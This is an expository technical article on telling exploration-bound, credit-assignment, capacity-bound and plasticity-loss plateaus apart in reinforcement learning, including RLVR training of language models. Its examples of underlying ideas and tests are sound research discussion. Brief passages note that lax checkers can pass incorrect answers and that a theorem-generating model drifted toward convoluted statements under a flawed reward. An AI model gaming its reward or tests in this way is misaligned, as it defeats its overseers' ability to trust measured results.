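# Distinguishing exploration-bound from capacity-bound plateaus in reinforcement learning

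## What can hold a learning agent at a ceiling

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a robot's surroundings or a set of mathematics problems. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes something of the environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent may receive a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, and the total reward along a rollout is its return. After a batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm updates the network's weights so that actions that led to high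 returns become more likely, and the agent tries again with the changed policy.

Scores in reinforcement learning usually climb quickly at first, then slowly, then hardly at all. A plateau is a stretch in which more compute or experience brings little or no gain. Some plateaus are harmless, because the agent has reached the best possible score. The others can have several quite different causes, and a flat learning curve alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

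Suppose an agent is in a maze with a coin worth 1 point near the entrance and a chest worth 10 points behind a locked door. The key is at the far end, and picking it up earns nothing. The best possible return is therefore 11. The agent learns within minutes to fetch the coin, then scores 1 on every rollout for a week. What keeps its score from rising?

### Four causes of a plateau

The agent may never have found the key. If the route from the entrance to the key and then to the door passes 20 forks with two branches each, an agent that picks branches at random and never turns back gets them all right about once in a million rollouts. The trained agent's chances are even lower, because it has learned to walk to the coin. An agent is exploration-bound when its own attempts almost never contain the better behaviour, since the update can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

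Language models can get into the same position because they are competent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in one of its small grid worlds, the models never discovered a safe path around a penalised tile, although the path was not difficult to walk. They could read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they never tried anything else. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters did not help.

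Suppose the agent does stumble on the key and the chest a few times. Each of those rollouts lasts several hundred moves and ends with 10 points. The reward doesn't distinguish actions that mattered, such as picking up the key perhaps 150 moves before the end, from those that didn't, such as bumping into a wall on the way. Working out which actions caused the reward is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace back to Marvin Minsky's formulation of 1961. Delay makes it harder, partly because most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a chest 150 moves away is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.005 points, so the coin looks much more valuable.

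A network may also be too small to represent the route. In the maze's west corridor, the agent must walk left without the key and right with it. In the east corridor, the directions are reversed. A single-layer network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, here the corridor and whether the agent has the key. Having the key therefore changes the sum by the same amount in both corridors. If it shifts the choice towards "right" in the west, it does so in the east too, so no setting of the weights produces the correct rule. Perfect experience and perfect credit assignment would not help, but adding a second layer would. This agent is capacity-bound because the better policy lies outside what its network can represent. The same definition applies to real networks, though they are seldom this small.

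Finally, a network can be large enough and still fail to learn because long training has reduced its ability to change, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down and saved its policy at regular intervals. They then trained networks to predict the return each saved policy would collect from a given state, one policy at a time. A network that restarted with random weights for each policy learned every prediction task, while one that kept its weights from task to task took longer and longer to reduce its error. In the maze, an agent that has lost plasticity after a week on the coin hardly learns from the rollouts when it finally collects some that include the key, although a freshly initialized copy of its network would learn the route from the same rollouts.

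### Splitting the shortfall

The agent's total shortfall is the best possible return minus the return that its policy earns on average. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, puts a further quantity between these two, namely the return of the best experience the agent has collected so far. This gives

optimal return − policy return = (optimal return − best experienced return) + (best experienced return − policy return).

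The middle quantity cancels, so the equation always holds, but each bracket reflects a different fault. In the maze the shortfall is 11 − 1 = 10. If no rollout ever reached the chest, the best experienced return is 1 and the shortfall splits into 10 + 0. If even one rollout collected the coin and then reached the chest, the best experienced return is 11 and the split is 0 + 10.

The bracket that contains the optimal return measures what the agent has failed to discover. When it accounts for the whole shortfall, the agent's record has no example of better behaviour to learn from, even with a larger network or a better update. A large value therefore suggests that exploration is limiting the agent. Some algorithms, however, can join the first half of one rollout to the second half of another and outperform both.

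The exploitation gap is the difference between the return of the agent's best rollout and the policy return. In a maze where the same moves always have the same result, the agent could match its best rollout by repeating the moves, so the gap is a real failure to use experience. The gap alone doesn't identify the cause of that failure, because an agent that credits the wrong moves, one whose network is too small and one whose network has lost its plasticity can all show the same gap of 10 points. Chance can also widen the gap, since in a random environment the best of a thousand rollouts may have been a lucky one that no policy could reliably repeat.

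Berseth attributes a large gap to the model and a small gap to the data. But an agent that has mastered its task also has a small gap, and in most tasks of interest nobody knows the optimal return. So a small gap indicates poor exploration only where there is independent reason to believe that a better score is possible. Under that condition, the split is useful in cases like one Berseth imagines, where two algorithms have the same average return. One generates excellent experience that it cannot use, while the other uses everything it generates but generates little of value. Their learning curves coincide, so average return alone cannot show that the first needs better learning and the second needs better exploration.

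### Language models and checked answers

A language model fits the same scheme. The model is the policy, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is a whole answer, or a whole run if the model works as an agent. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models. RLVR replaces the second model that was usually used to score answers, which had learned to imitate human preferences, with a function that checks them. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the model's final number with the known solution and gives a fixed reward if they agree (10 in *Tulu 3*, 1 in many later papers) and 0 otherwise. The objective often includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting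 model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other domains that allow such checking, including program code, formal proofs and games. It also notes that an incorrect answer can still pass the check, for instance when the tests for a program are too lax.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is the most familiar algorithm for this kind of training. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

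advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers in a group are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the others. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing answers within a group saves memory because it removes the need for a separate network to estimate values. However, credit assignment is crude. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a solution that ends correctly becomes more likely along with the rest. If all the answers in a group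 fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no signal.

The third piece of vocabulary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. Its average over a collection of problems is the share that a model can be expected to solve within k tries. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. One draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

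pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked from the n without replacement, are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 200 are correct, the estimate of pass@1 is 0.01 and that of pass@100 is about 0.75. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 1 percent into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead. That yields 0.63, and on average the shortcut comes out too low.

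### Two senses of "capacity"

In the maze, capacity means what the network could represent under some setting of its weights. In the debate over whether RLVR teaches language models anything new, "reasoning capacity" instead means the set of problems that a model can solve within many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure reasoning capacity in this second sense, using pass@k at large k, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and found that the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models did better once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percent at k = 128. They conclude that the reasoning of the trained models remains bounded by that of the base model.

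Whether or not this conclusion is right, the boundary it describes is not a limit on what the network can represent. The boundary depends on k. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even tokens picked uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. The boundary also shifts with training while the network stays the same size. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts, and found that ordinary RLVR brought some of them within reach, although other problems dropped out of reach.

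In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected just 20 problems near the edge of what a model could solve, trained the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then ran standard GRPO on a wider set. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the five base models. The networks had evidently been large enough for the additional solutions but had no realistic chance of producing them unaided. This makes the limit one of exploration, even though it is called capacity.

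A lower bound in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) supports this. It implies that reinforcement learning finds a near-optimal policy efficiently only if the base model already covers the good answers reasonably well. Otherwise, the algorithm must explore by brute force, and the amount of exploration required grows exponentially. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes the base models' lead at large k to the way training redistributes probability across problems, and rejects the idea of an absolute ceiling. "Reach within k attempts" would be a less misleading name for what this literature measures, and "capacity-bound" is best kept for a network that could not represent the better policy at all.

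### Why the causes are hard to separate, and why it matters

The four causes are hard to tell apart because agents collect their own examples with their current policy, so a fault in one place alters everything downstream. If agents learned from a fixed set of examples, the causes would be fairly easy to distinguish. Nikishin and colleagues call this problem the exploration confounder. For example, an agent that has lost its plasticity keeps walking to the coin and never comes near the key. Its recorded split is 10 + 0, which looks like a pure failure of exploration, although the fault began in the network. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) lists insufficient exploration among the problems that plasticity loss contributes to.

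A better network also improves the data, because it gets further into the maze. In the Atari game BattleZone, Berseth replaced the usual three-layer network with the much larger ResNet-18. The agent then produced rollouts with higher returns but failed to learn adequately from them, so the exploitation gap widened. A rise in score after someone enlarges the network therefore does not prove that the old network was too small, because the old network might have done just as well on the new one's data.

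Different plateaus need different remedies. An agent that never finds the key needs a bonus for visiting new places, a hint, or a search procedure. If it finds the key but doesn't learn to use it, a small reward for picking it up may be enough. A network that is too small needs more units, and one that has lost its plasticity needs fresh weights. Nikishin and colleagues gave stalled Atari agents fresh weights without changing the number of trainable parameters or the agents' predictions at the moment of the switch. In Phoenix, where the score had stopped changing, the final return doubled. They call loss of plasticity their best interpretation of such gains, which seems fair, since neither more trainable parameters nor a sudden change of behaviour can explain them. The same treatment made no difference in Assault. At around 2,800 points, that game enters a phase that requires an action the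 agent previously had no use for, and fresh weights do not help the agent discover it. Practitioners who train language models also have to choose between remedies. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a manual of failed and repaired training runs, recommends first checking whether the task is reachable at all and how sparse the reward is when the solve rate stays flat but rewards are above zero.

Of the four causes of a plateau, only a capacity limit shows that the model could not have done better. The agent that collects only coins because it has never seen the key might score 11 points if given one hint. Its score of 1 would then understate its ability by a factor of eleven, which is a serious error in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

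## Checking that the plateau is real

A flat learning curve may come from the measurement instead of the agent. The test may be too noisy or too easy to show progress, the checker may reject correct answers, or a length limit may cut rollouts off before they finish. Checking for these faults has to come first because the experiments that distinguish the four causes rely on the same scores. It also takes little work compared with those experiments.

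### Noisy scores, faulty tests and faulty checkers

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds rarely end at the same score, because they sample different rollouts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics three times with the same recipe and estimated where each run would level off. The estimates varied by at most ±0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper treats differences below 0.02 as noise. Three runs is a small sample, and the team had chosen this recipe for its stability, so a less stable recipe probably needs a wider margin.

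The test also adds noise. If a model answers n fixed problems m times each and gets a share p of the answers right, the standard error of that share is at most √(p(1 − p)/(nm)). For p = 0.45, this bound is 0.004 on the validation set of Khatri and colleagues, which has 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, and 0.016 on a set of 30 competition problems with 32 answers each. A gain of one percentage point between two checkpoints would show up on the large set but be hidden by noise on the small one, where slow progress can look like a plateau for a long time.

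A curve can also flatten because the test is too easy. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles of five difficulty levels. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon came close to the maximum score and their measured gain per unit of compute shrank, although most models still had room to improve on the third and fourth levels. The models solved almost nothing on the fifth level, so a curve for that level alone would have been flat because the puzzles were too hard. Plotting the score separately for each level reveals both problems.

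Some tests contain questions that nobody could answer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems that software had translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Translation errors make some statements false. The team first discarded every statement whose negation an existing prover could prove. They then used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to label 5,000 of the remaining statements, and dropped the 1,677 labeled unprovable. If all those labels were right, a perfect prover would have plateaued at 66 percent of the 5,000. Some labels were probably wrong, so the maximum for the cleaned set of 3,323 is unknown.

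Checkers also make mistakes. The survey *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the reference, and that superficial cues can sway a language model acting as judge. A checker that rejects a tenth of all correct answers caps the measured score at 90 percent. It also distorts training. For example, if a model trained with GRPO gives eight correct answers to a problem, the checker might reject one because it is written as 0.5 and the reference as 1/2. The group's mean reward is then 0.875 and its standard deviation 0.33, so the rejected answer receives an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each, and the update makes a correct solution less likely because of its notation.

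It isn't always obvious whether the checker is at fault. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for five facts about axolotls through a software tool. Qwen3-14B-Base wrote one correct call to the tool and passed. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model wrote the same correct call, but then simulated further exchanges with the tool, repeated the call, and failed. Its score on the whole benchmark fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent. The failure is genuine if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model would work inside a real tool system, but an artefact if it is meant to measure whether the model can choose the right call. Telling this kind of failure from a wrong call requires reading the failed rollouts.

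A reward can also favour the wrong thing during training. In Bailey and colleagues' method, a second model writes practice theorems for the prover and is rewarded when they are suitably difficult. With no other control on quality, the second model drifted towards long, convoluted statements full of "or". The prover had more solvable practice theorems, but it solved fewer of the target theorems than it did with better-controlled practice. If training reward keeps climbing while the test score stays flat, the reward may have this kind of fault.

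### Token limits

Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and nearly every set-up limits how many tokens they can use. A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trains models by giving them the opening of a solution. It defines a problem as hard for a model if the estimated pass@k is about zero at a sufficiently large k. A short token limit can make easy problems look hard, because truncated rollouts lower the estimate. Qu and colleagues find that training on such problems is often easy, since the model learns to compress its reasoning and has no difficult exploration to do. They therefore let rollouts run to completion, up to 32,000 tokens, and used values of k up to 128. In their opening example, fewer than half the problems in a well-known training collection yielded a correct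 answer in 32 attempts, but the limit was only 16,000 tokens, so truncation may explain some of the failures.

Truncating rollouts can lower a plateau. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the same network's estimated final pass rate rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Truncation can also destabilize training. At their usual batch size, this typically happened once the limit cut off 10 to 15 percent of rollouts, and scores then fell and did not recover without intervention. Plotting the truncated share next to the score and retesting the stalled checkpoint with twice the limit are useful checks. If the score jumps in the retest, the model could already solve more problems than it could finish within the original limit.

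### Fitting a sigmoid to the curve

A curve that passes these checks may still be rising too slowly for the eye. Researchers therefore fit a formula to it and read off where it is heading. The usual choice for reinforcement learning on language models is the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues introduced for this purpose:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

Here C is the training compute used so far, often measured in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems at that point. R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute grows without limit. The fraction 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is the share of the eventual gain made so far. It equals one half when C = Cmid, and a larger B makes the curve steeper around that point.

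The study behind this formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team tested the model on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 training steps. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits because early training often stalls briefly or departs from the trend. They compared design choices one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a single recipe. They then reverted one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting each curve on the first half and checking it on the second. The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours.

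A change that raises A lets the model end up higher. One that lowers Cmid or raises B only gets it to the same place sooner, so its advantage disappears if training continues. An early comparison can therefore be misleading. For example, the run with a 32,000-token limit learned more slowly than the 14,000-token runs but had a higher ceiling. The fit gives Cmid = 2,542 and B = 1.92 for the 14,000-token runs, and Cmid = 11,272 and B = 1.89 for the 32,000-token run. By these fits, training under the shorter limit had made 90 percent of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the 32,000-token run had made only 34 percent.

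A nearly flat stretch may be the early part of the sigmoid rather than the approach to its ceiling. On a logarithmic compute axis, the slope is (A − R0) · B · q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the total gain made so far, so the curve is as flat at q = 0.05 as at q = 0.95. The 32,000-token run would have looked nearly flat at 2,500 GPU-hours, when it had made about 6 percent of its gain.

Whether a design choice raises the ceiling or only adds speed depends on the rest of the recipe. For example, the programs that generate rollouts and those that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, removing the same fix made little difference, and reverting any single choice left A within the 0.02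 margin. A therefore depends on the combination of network, starting weights, training problems and algorithm.

### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

The best evidence for the method is the run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when the fit started at 1,500 GPU-hours and 0.74 when it started at 5,000, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times.

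Shen and colleagues tried the same formula on their chess models and found that the data hardly constrained the ceiling, A. They argue that nobody can identify it reliably without runs long enough to reach saturation. Only their smallest family of models, with 20 million parameters, reached saturation, and they estimate that the larger ones would have needed about ten times more reinforcement learning compute per run. This is consistent with the earlier success. With the published values for the long run (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the curve had made 93 percent of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, so the data used for the fit already included the bend, and the prediction extended to only twice the compute covered by those data.

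Cheng and colleagues show what can happen when the bend is less clear. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in one run and on mathematics plus some programming in another. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear law to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, almost twice the compute. Under the log-linear law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run flattened and followed the sigmoid on most benchmarks. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both laws approximate the same dynamics over a short enough range. A good fit to early data is therefore no reason to prefer either law.

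The fitted ceiling also depends on the unit of compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, but steps take longer as rollouts grow, so the points are spaced differently. The model scored 0.367 at step 200, which means the run was nearly finished according to the training-step fit but had almost 12 percentage points left to gain according to the GPU-hour fit.

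Bailey and colleagues report steadier fits. They refitted their main curve to 100 random halves of its data points, and the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent. Dropping the last 30 percent of the run lowered it by 1.6 percent. But each random half still spans the whole run, so the 1.1 percent shows that the fit doesn't depend on a few points, not what a second seed would give or what happens after the last point. Their curve also counts the theorems proved at least once so far, a total that can never fall and is smoother than an average pass rate. Adding a model that scores the practice theorems for relevance and clarity raised the fitted ceiling from 65.5 to 67.1 percent, a difference hardly larger than the shift from dropping the end of the run. The team sensibly treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceilings.

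The constraint can be weak. Suppose a model scored 0.30 before reinforcement learning and was tested between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. One candidate curve has A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000, and the other has A = 0.80, B = 0.6 and Cmid = 9,000.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with ceiling 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.514 | 0.550 | 0.594 |
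| Curve with ceiling 0.80 | 0.406 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.558 | 0.705 |

Over the observed range, the curves are never more than 0.01 apart, which is less than the standard error of the 30-problem test above. A 1,000-problem test might separate them, but only if the true curve were exactly a sigmoid, which nobody has reason to assume. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by 0.11. If the lower curve is right, the run had made 83 percent of its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours and was close to a plateau, but if the higher one is right, it was barely past halfway. A log-linear law that starts at 0.405 and gains 0.15 with every tenfold increase in GPU-hours also stays within 0.01 of both curves up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and it has no ceiling.

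### What the height of the ceiling depends on

Even if a run has been long enough and its ceiling is secure, a low ceiling might suggest that the network is too small, and one finding seems at first to support that reading. Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in held-out data, here the next move in human chess games. They compared 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and estimated each model's score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Lower loss almost always went with a higher score, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. When they left out each run in turn and predicted its curve from its measured loss and the other 35 runs, the typical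 error was about 0.01.

Larger networks reach lower losses, so capacity could explain this correlation. But more pretraining data also lowers the loss, which let the team vary the loss while keeping the size fixed. They took 14 checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and gave each the same further training. Even at this fixed size, lower loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning. Among ten chess models with 20 million parameters each, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47.

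Those ten networks could all represent the same policies, and some with better starting weights scored much higher than the model that levelled off near 0.12. Capacity therefore doesn't explain the worst model's plateau, though the best model's 0.47 may or may not be close to a true limit. The comparison also doesn't show why poor pretraining hurts. Good moves may be too rare for reinforcement learning to find, or the weights may be harder to improve. Loss accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the ten ceilings in a linear fit, but the rank correlation was only 0.73, which suggests that a few extreme models account for much of the fit. Even so, among comparable runs, a model that scores well below the level its loss predicts probably had a problem in its reinforcement learning.

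Changing the training problems can also raise a ceiling. Bailey and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to their best run of ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the invented practice theorems added. In fewer than 80 rounds, the model passed the ceiling estimated for ordinary training, so that ceiling can't have been the network's capacity.

The sigmoid only relates score to compute, so the cause of a plateau cannot be determined from the curve's shape. In the maze, the agent that never finds the key and the one whose network is too small could level off with the same R0, A, B and Cmid.

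## Comparing the agent with its own best attempts

A curve of average returns doesn't show how the returns of individual rollouts differ. A log of each rollout's return is enough to estimate the exploitation gap between an agent's best rollouts and its policy. Berseth built an estimator that uses such a log and applied it to two widely used algorithms.

### Computing the gap

The estimator requires the returns of whole past rollouts, which these algorithms do not record. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy on a fresh batch of rollouts and then discards them. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each action, keeps past experience in a replay buffer but does not track the return of each rollout. Berseth therefore adds a wrapper that logs every reward and the end of every rollout.

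In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same result, the yardstick is the return of the best single rollout. In a random environment, it is the mean return of the top 5 percent:

J_top = (sum of the k highest returns in D) / k, with k = |D|/20,

where D is the log and |D| the number of rollouts in it. Berseth computes J_top once over all experience since training began and once over recent experience only. The lifetime version is a demanding standard, because the agent may no longer have those rollouts to learn from. The recent version covers what is still in the replay buffer. Subtracting the policy's average return gives the gap:

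gap = J_top − J_policy.

Since games score on different scales, Berseth divides each gap by the distance between the top rollouts and the starting policy, then averages over the tasks:

normalised gap = average over tasks of (J_top − J_policy) / (J_top − J_start).

If the top rollouts in a game average 500 points, the current policy averages 200 and the starting policy averaged 50, the normalised gap is (500 − 200)/(500 − 50), or 0.67. The policy has made a third of the improvement that its best rollouts show is possible. The normalised gap is useless for an agent that has never beaten its starting policy, because the denominator is close to zero.

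A large gap between the agent's average return and its best attempts suggests poor learning, while a small gap suggests poor exploration if the best attempts are still below the optimum. However, the way the best attempts are measured can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one maze rollout in 1,000 reaches the chest and earns 11 points, while the rest earn 1 point. The top 50 rollouts average 1.2 points, so the gap is about 0.2 and exploration appears to be the problem. Using only the best rollout makes the gap about 10, which suggests poor learning instead. Averaging over the top 5 percent reduces the effect of lucky rollouts but hides rare discoveries, so the single best rollout is the better measure when the environment is deterministic.

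### Gaps in games and control tasks

Berseth trained PPO and DQN on Atari games, on MinAtar (simplified versions of a few Atari games), on the survival game Craftax and on simulated control tasks, with four random seeds each. HalfCheetah is a control task in which a two-legged robot learns to run, and common algorithms already master it. PPO reached a high return there, with almost no gap between its best experience and its policy. On harder tasks, the best experience was typically two to three times as good as the policy.

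Across five Atari games used to represent the full collection, the normalised gap was about 0.68. It was similar whether computed from lifetime or recent experience, so the agents were still producing good rollouts. In many tasks, the gap did not shrink with further training.

The most surprising result is for Montezuma's Revenge, where the log contained many high-return rollouts while the policy's average return stayed near zero. Researchers usually cite this game as a pure exploration problem, because the player may need a long series of correct actions before earning any reward. (Berseth's text lists DQN as the algorithm for this result, but the figure and Berseth's web summary list PPO.) *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2017 study of how researchers evaluate Atari agents, reports the same pattern for DQN, which occasionally collected a reward in this game but did not learn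 to do so consistently. Exploration can still be a problem in the same game, since the agent may fail to learn from the first rewards and also never find the later ones.

Berseth then added random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Returns rose, but the gap also widened. Larger networks had a similar effect. With a ResNet-18, the gap grew in NameThisGame as it had in BattleZone. Berseth also compared six network depths between 4 and 256 layers in HalfCheetah, and the gap increased with depth. If the shallow networks had been too small to represent good behaviour, extra layers should have narrowed the gap. Berseth interprets this as a sign that deeper networks are harder to optimise.

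### Lucky rollouts

The comparison assumes that the top rollouts show behaviour the policy could repeat. Suppose instead that a policy's returns follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, that the spread comes entirely from chance in the environment, and that no policy could achieve a higher mean. The top 5 percent of its rollouts would still average about 162, which is 62 points above what any policy could average.

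Other distributions give much larger gaps. In each row below, the policy is already optimal and averages 100 points, and the starting policy earned 0.

| Distribution of returns | Mean of the top 5% | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 30 | 162 | 0.38 |
| Exponential | 400 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 points one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The exponential case is plausible for a video game. It arises when an agent scores at a steady rate until an unavoidable accident, equally likely at every moment, ends the game. Its gap of 0.75 is larger than the 0.68 that Berseth found on Atari. Luck may not explain the Atari result, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how widely each policy's returns vary. A gap due to luck would also persist through training, so the persistence of the Atari gap does not establish Berseth's conclusion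 that the agents need better optimisation rather than more experience.

The best single return is also biased because it keeps rising as the log grows. In the normal example, the highest of 1,000 returns is about 197 on average, and the highest of 100,000 is about 232. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns of the same bias in reporting an agent's best score over training, and recommends a second, independent evaluation of the agent from that point. Anyone who saves the policy regularly can do the same for the exploitation gap by running the version that produced the record over new episodes. If its new average is no higher than the current policy's, the record came from chance, either in the environment or in the agent's choice of actions, and not from a better policy that the agent has since forgotten.

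Luck also complicates comparisons between algorithms. On the five Atari games, DQN had the higher average return but PPO had the smaller recent gap, from which Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) points out that in some random environments the spread of returns depends on the policy. More erratic play would give DQN a larger gap even if it learned from its experience as well as PPO did. Similarly, the exploration bonus makes an agent's behaviour more varied, which could raise the top 5 percent relative to the average without harming learning.

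A rollout can earn a high return through luck, despite a bad action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three actions. The first is safe and always earns 1 point. The second is a gamble that earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is a different losing gamble. If an agent tries all three equally often, two thirds of the rollouts that return exactly 1 point took the safe action and one third took the second action. A policy that copies these rollouts averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or −0.17 points, while always taking the safe action would earn 1.

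How much of the gap an agent could close depends on how much its actions affect the expected return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that picks between them at random succeeds half the time, and its best rollouts return 1, so the gap between its average and best returns is 0.5. Always choosing the better option would gain 0.005, a hundredth of the gap. Imitating the successful rollouts would gain only 0.00005, because they contain the two options in almost equal numbers.

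Russo also examines the effect of imitating only the rollouts above a cut-off, such as the top 5 percent. In a simulated choice among 100 options, 99 have volatile rewards with a mean of 0.5 and one has steady rewards with a mean of 0.9. A moderately high cut-off favours the steady option and works better than weighting rollouts by their actual reward. If the cut-off is too high, the selected rollouts come mostly from the volatile options, and imitating them makes the policy worse.

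### Replaying the best rollout

In a deterministic environment, one can test whether the best return is repeatable by replaying the recorded actions. A decomposition by Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, shows why this works. They write the return G of a rollout as

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

V(s₀) is the policy's average return from the starting state, and γ is the discount factor. A is the advantage of the chosen action, or how much better it is on average than the policy's usual choice in that state. B is how much better or worse the next state turned out than expected after that action. Pan and Schölkopf call the A terms skill and the B terms luck. If someone wins a lottery, A is zero because every ticket had the same expected value, and the whole prize is in B. In a deterministic environment B is always zero, so a rollout can beat the average from its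 starting state only through its actions.

Berseth ran this check on deterministic versions of MinAtar games. The best single rollout scored higher than the top 5 percent, which scored higher than the policy. Replaying the same actions in these games gives the same score, so luck in the environment cannot explain those gaps, and the normal example above could not occur there.

The agent's own randomness can still contribute to the gap. DQN occasionally takes a random action to explore, and a single one can ruin a good rollout. When Berseth switched these random actions off, the policy for Breakout came close to the average of its top 5 percent. The network had apparently learned most of the good behaviour already, so little of the gap came from a failure to learn. In Space Invaders, a large gap remained. PPO's policy did worse on HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge without randomness, perhaps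 because it soon reached unfamiliar states. It is therefore worth measuring the policy's average with and without random actions before interpreting a gap.

Replay also proves only that a fixed list of actions works. A policy has to choose its actions from what it observes, so a network that receives only the current screen cannot reproduce the list if two moments in a game look identical but require different actions. This would be a limit on what the network can represent, but the gap does not reveal it.

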